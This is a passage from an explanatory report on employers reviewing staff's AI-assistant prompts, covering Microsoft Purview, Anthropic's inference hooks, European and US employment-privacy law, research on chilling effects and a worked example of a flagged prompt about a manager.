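It is much clearer that the provider's staff read less. For the merger memo, this is a major improvement, because the bank's own lawyers can review the flag under the bank's trading restrictions. But the total number of conversations read may not fall. If the bank's analysts open all 175 conversations, they will still see 168 innocent ones, which may describe their colleagues. The bank could reduce this by checking each alert against its list of authorised security tests before opening any text. If that cleared 60 alerts a month, its analysts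 would have 115 left to read.

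## When the employer reviews its own staff's AI use

An analyst at the bank may have clearance to read client secrets, unlike a provider's contractor in Manila. But the employee who wrote the prompt probably has more reason to worry about the analyst than about a contractor they will never meet, because the analyst might know their manager, sit on a promotion panel or repeat the story at lunch.

Reviewers inside a company can also have conflicts of interest. If an employee asks the assistant how to report fraud by the finance director, an alert could go to someone whose bonus the director sets. A security team might be lenient about its own members' prompts, and the company may want to play down misuse that could make it lose access to a model. The company should bar reviewers from handling alerts about their own team or anyone they report to, and send alerts about senior executives to an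 outside lawyer.

Employers also tend to look for more than providers do. Anthropic's EFS looks for serious misuse such as cyberattacks. Microsoft's tools also let employers search for harassment, profanity and leaks of confidential information, which can greatly increase the number of ordinary conversations a reviewer sees.

### What Microsoft Purview shows a reviewer

Purview's Communication Compliance checks staff messages, including Copilot prompts and responses, against policies the employer sets. To open a match, a person must have a reviewing role and be a named reviewer for that policy. According to Microsoft, the reviewer then sees the full text that caused the match. By default, Purview shows reviewers with the analyst role a pseudonym such as "AnonIS8-988" instead of a username, but Microsoft says investigators always see real names.

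According to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*, Purview also labels each message as positive, negative or neutral, so that reviewers can look at negative ones first. A message about an illness or a bad manager will probably be labeled negative, so reviewers could see an employee's private problems first. They can also download messages and see the employee's earlier matches.

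Purview keeps a copy of each match for a year unless the employer chooses another period, from one month to seven years. When a reviewer marks certain false alarms as misclassified, Purview offers to send the message and its attachments to Microsoft. A bank that does its own reviews to keep content away from outsiders should tell its reviewers to decline.

Microsoft suggests that customers new to AI assistants might want to review every interaction to see how people use them. At the bank, that would let reviewers read any of 8.4 million interactions a month. Purview lists prompts and responses separately, so these could appear as 16.8 million entries. The bank could learn much the same from anonymous usage statistics.

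A separate function, Insider Risk Management, looks for signs of data theft and similar threats. In June 2026, Microsoft began letting analysts who use it read the text of prompts and responses linked to a risk indicator while the username stays hidden. The feature is on by default, according to Microsoft's notice, which itelio's *Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management* reproduces. *Microsoft Purview*, published by the German news site heise online, compared reading prompts "while preserving privacy protections" to a square circle. Its headline stressed that analysts can unmask users, but the notice describes unmasking as a separate step that needs authorisation.

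That access still weakens the pseudonym, because the text can reveal who wrote it. Microsoft also warns that Insider Risk Management doesn't hide names inside files and that alerts exported to its eDiscovery tools show real usernames.

An employer can divide the work so that no one has too much control. In one setup Microsoft describes, administrators set policies but can't open alerts, while investigators open alerts but can't change policies. Employers can also limit investigators to one region so that, for example, only German investigators see German staff's messages. But Microsoft also offers a role that can do both jobs, and a large company should avoid giving it to anyone who reviews prompts.

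### Inspecting prompts with Anthropic's inference hooks

Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) announced a different kind of tool in August, as a beta for Claude Enterprise customers. The tool lets a customer's security software check each prompt before the model receives it. Anthropic sends the conversation to a server that the customer or its security supplier runs, and the server has five seconds by default to allow or deny the request. If the server denies the request, the employee sees the reason.

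No one has to read anything for this to work. The bank could block prompts that contain client account numbers, for example, and the employee could remove the numbers and try again. The software can't remove them itself, because Anthropic's technical guide, *Inference hooks*, rules out redaction. If an HR officer pastes in an email with one unnecessary diagnosis, the software would therefore have to block or allow the whole request.

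Anthropic's hook system stores only settings and details such as verdicts and times, so by default it gives a reviewer no text. But each request sends the customer's server the whole conversation, including text from attachments and the results of tool calls. Anthropic lists archiving these transcripts as one possible use. An employer that did so would have a searchable record of everything its staff had asked, including prompts that broke no rule.

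A "shadow mode" records what the software would have blocked without blocking it. Before anyone reads any prompts, the bank could use this mode to count how many a new rule would catch. The bank can also exempt people in certain roles, such as employee representatives. Executives could misuse this to exempt themselves, so someone independent should check the list of exemptions.

An employer can sometimes use counts without reading any conversations. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) described a Microsoft preview that scored users by how often they sent harmful requests and how serious the requests were. The customer received a report of counts and scores that identified each user by an ID instead of a name. This can also help the customer decide which few conversations to open.

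### The European tests for reading employees' messages

The main European ruling concerned ordinary instant messages. In 2007, a Romanian company dismissed an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, after reading messages on an account he had set up to answer customers. Some were to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. The company had banned private use of its equipment.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour by eleven votes to six. It found that the Romanian courts had failed to check whether the employer had monitored messages fairly, but it didn't forbid employers to monitor them. The Court's *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) sets out six tests for national courts. The table applies them to the bank.

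| Test | What the bank should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Notice | It told staff beforehand that people might read their prompts |
| Extent | It limited how many prompts reviewers read, for how long, and how many people saw the results |
| Reasons | It had a good reason to read the content, such as a suspected leak |
| Less intrusive methods | Blocking, counting or automated scanning would not have been enough |
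| Consequences | It used the results for the aim it had declared |
| Safeguards | Reviewers couldn't open content unless staff had advance notice that this might happen |

A policy that states "we log AI use" would probably fail the first test, because the notice must make clear that someone may read the content. Capturing every interaction to see how people use the assistant would be hard to justify under the third and fourth tests.

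The European Court of Human Rights applied the tests again in *Case of Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025). A company was entitled to see the call records for an employee's work phone to work out who should pay for each call. It then requested records to find out whether he had been abroad on days when the attendance register showed him at work. The records also revealed whom he had contacted, which the company didn't need to know. The Ukrainian courts had held that none of this was his personal data, and the European court found that they had failed to protect him.

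An employer that collects prompts to look for stolen logins and then searches them for lazy employees is doing something similar. The comparison has limits because the case concerned phone records. In 2025, Italy's data-protection authority fined the Lombardy region €50,000 over records of employees' web browsing and email, but that decision didn't involve AI prompts either. Still, prompts usually reveal more than phone or browsing records, so employees should have at least as strong a claim.

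Employers don't always have to tell a suspected employee that they are being monitored. The European Court of Human Rights' *Surveillance at workplace* (2022) summarises a Spanish case in which a supermarket used hidden cameras after noticing heavy losses. The court accepted this because the employer had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct. That reasoning might support secretly reading the prompts of one person suspected of stealing client data, but it gives little support for secretly reading everyone's.

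### Regulators and works councils

The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, requires employers to carry out an impact assessment before monitoring emails or messages. Its guidance, *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, explains that such monitoring is high-risk and likely to capture sensitive details such as health data. The guidance mentions chat functions in collaboration tools. Employers should treat AI prompts the same way, since they often contain the same emails.

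ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* raises particular concern about monitoring what workers tell their union representatives. Purview and the inference hooks both let an employer exclude those representatives' prompts from routine review. That wouldn't protect a worker who uses the assistant to draft a message to a representative, so reviewers also need an instruction to stop reading when they recognise such a message.

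British workers may gain a say in whether their employers monitor them. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that closed on September 30, 2026, sought views on workplace monitoring technologies. One option would make employers negotiate with unions or elected representatives before introducing such technologies, according to the law firm Birketts. Another is a code of practice, with compensation adjusted by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably ignores it, but neither option is law.

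German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, already have this right. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before using technology to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council can therefore insist on rules about who reads prompts and what the bank may do with them.

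A company let its staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, and its works council tried to stop this. In 2024, the Hamburg labour court found that the council had no right to co-determination over monitoring, because the employer couldn't see what employees typed. The bank can see what its staff type into Copilot, so it would almost certainly need its council's agreement.

### American law

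American employers have much more freedom. Federal wiretapping law allows monitoring with an employee's consent, which companies usually obtain through a policy that staff sign. The Stored Communications Act also exempts the company that provides a communications service, and courts have applied this to employers' own email systems. Some states require notice. Since 2022, for example, New York has required private employers to tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring.

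Other laws restrict what an employer does with the information. Most private-sector workers have a federal right to act together over their working conditions, even without a union. A manager who punished someone for using an AI assistant to draft a joint complaint could break the law, although one person's private complaint may not be protected.

Disability law has a similar gap. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to keep medical information confidential if they obtained it through a medical inquiry or examination, so a diagnosis that an employee volunteers in a prompt may not be covered. The employer still can't dismiss someone because of a disability, but the employee might struggle to prove that the disability was the reason.

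### How monitoring affects what people ask

In research for ICO (2023), 70% of the public said they would find workplace monitoring intrusive. Fewer than one in five would feel comfortable taking a new job if they knew the employer would monitor them, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICO releases guidance on employee monitoring*. These are stated attitudes, and people may behave differently once they have the job.

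Behavioural research suggests that people hold back when they think a person is listening. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had more than 150 adults talk to an animated interviewer about their health and feelings, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose things and showed sadness more openly. An employee who learns that a colleague may read their conversation with an AI could plausibly react like those who believed a person was in control.

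People may also avoid whole subjects. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by roughly 20% after newspapers revealed in June 2013 that the US government was conducting mass surveillance. Other events could have contributed to the fall, and employees may fear a manager more or less than a government.

Electronic monitoring appears to have a small average effect on stress at work. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of employees and found a correlation of 0.11 between the two, so monitoring accounted for about 1% of the differences in stress between employees. Monitoring had practically no relationship with performance. Most of this research concerned monitoring of work output, which is less personal than an AI prompt about a diagnosis.

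None of these studies tested a workplace AI assistant, so the bank can't use them to estimate how many questions its staff would stop asking. It could find out more by announcing human review in some offices a month before others and comparing automated counts of prompts on broad topics such as health and legal rights. If the counts fell, some staff might have moved their questions to personal accounts, where the bank's confidential material has weaker protection, rather than stopped asking them.

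### A prompt about an illness and a manager

In a hypothetical case, an employee in the bank's Frankfurt office has epilepsy, and her manager keeps putting her on night shifts. She asks Copilot to help her write a complaint to HR and adds that she could kill him. A Purview policy on threats flags the prompt.

By default, an analyst would see her pseudonym and the full prompt, probably with a negative label. Anyone who knew the team could identify her from the epilepsy and the night shifts. Purview also includes a template that reviewers can use to notify an employee's manager about an alert, which in this case would warn the person she is complaining about. The bank should disable that template for AI prompts and agree rules like these with its works council:

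| Decision | Rule for this prompt |
|---|---|
| First reader | One analyst from another department and preferably another German office, with training in judging threats |
| Details to mask | Both people's names, the team, the shift pattern and the diagnosis |
| When to reveal her name | When the analyst and a second reviewer outside her reporting line both think the threat could be real |
| What to tell HR and her manager | Nothing, if the analyst clears the flag |
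| What the bank may not use for discipline | Her illness, her complaint, her angry words and any minor rule-breaking in the same conversation |

Purview's pseudonyms wouldn't mask the details in the text, so the bank would need other software to mask them. Without it, the analyst would learn about the epilepsy, which is a good reason to choose an analyst who doesn't know the team.

The analyst can clear this flag without learning her name. The words "could kill him" appear in a request for help with a formal complaint, and she mentions no plan, weapon or date. If she wrote that she was bringing a knife on Thursday, the analyst should reveal her name immediately and have the second reviewer check the decision afterwards. The bank would then need to warn the manager about the danger, but it still would not need to disclose the epilepsy.

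After the flag is cleared, somebody at the bank still knows that a manager may be endangering an employee's health. A court might later ask why the bank did nothing, but forwarding her draft to HR would take the decision to complain away from her. The best compromise is to send her account a standard notice that someone reviewed a prompt, found no misuse and told nobody in her department, with instructions for making a confidential complaint.

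The ban on disciplinary use has to work before a dispute reaches court, because Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2023 that an employer and works council can't agree to make evidence inadmissible. The analyst should therefore be unable to send the prompt to her manager or HR without the second reviewer's approval. If the same conversation showed that she had deliberately copied client data to a competitor, the bank could open a separate investigation under its announced policy on leaks, but it shouldn't search her other prompts for unrelated faults.

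The bank should set this policy to keep copies for one month, the shortest available period, and check how long it stores the original conversation.

### Firms without trained reviewers

The IT firm helping the hospital might have 25 staff, including one security specialist. A pseudonym would offer little protection, because the specialist would have only 24 colleagues to consider and probably knows how each of them writes. The only other person who could review an alert may be the owner, who is also everyone's manager.

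The tools may not suit such a firm either. Communication Compliance requires a higher-level Microsoft licence for each employee it covers, and inference hooks need a Claude Enterprise plan and a working security server. A German firm this small may also have no works council, because one exists only if employees elect it.

A small firm should review much less. It could block the most obvious leaks automatically and limit human review to a few serious categories, such as cyberattacks and threats to life. A one-page policy could name the person who reads alerts and a substitute who reads any alert about that person. If nobody at the firm is independent enough, it could pay an outside security company or lawyer to review the rare serious case and report only whether the firm needs to act.

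The firm would need the hospital's permission before showing its emails to an outside reviewer, just as it does before showing them to the AI provider. For an employee with a private illness, though, a stranger at the provider could be a better reader than the owner of a 25-person firm. The owner should ask staff which they prefer before choosing.
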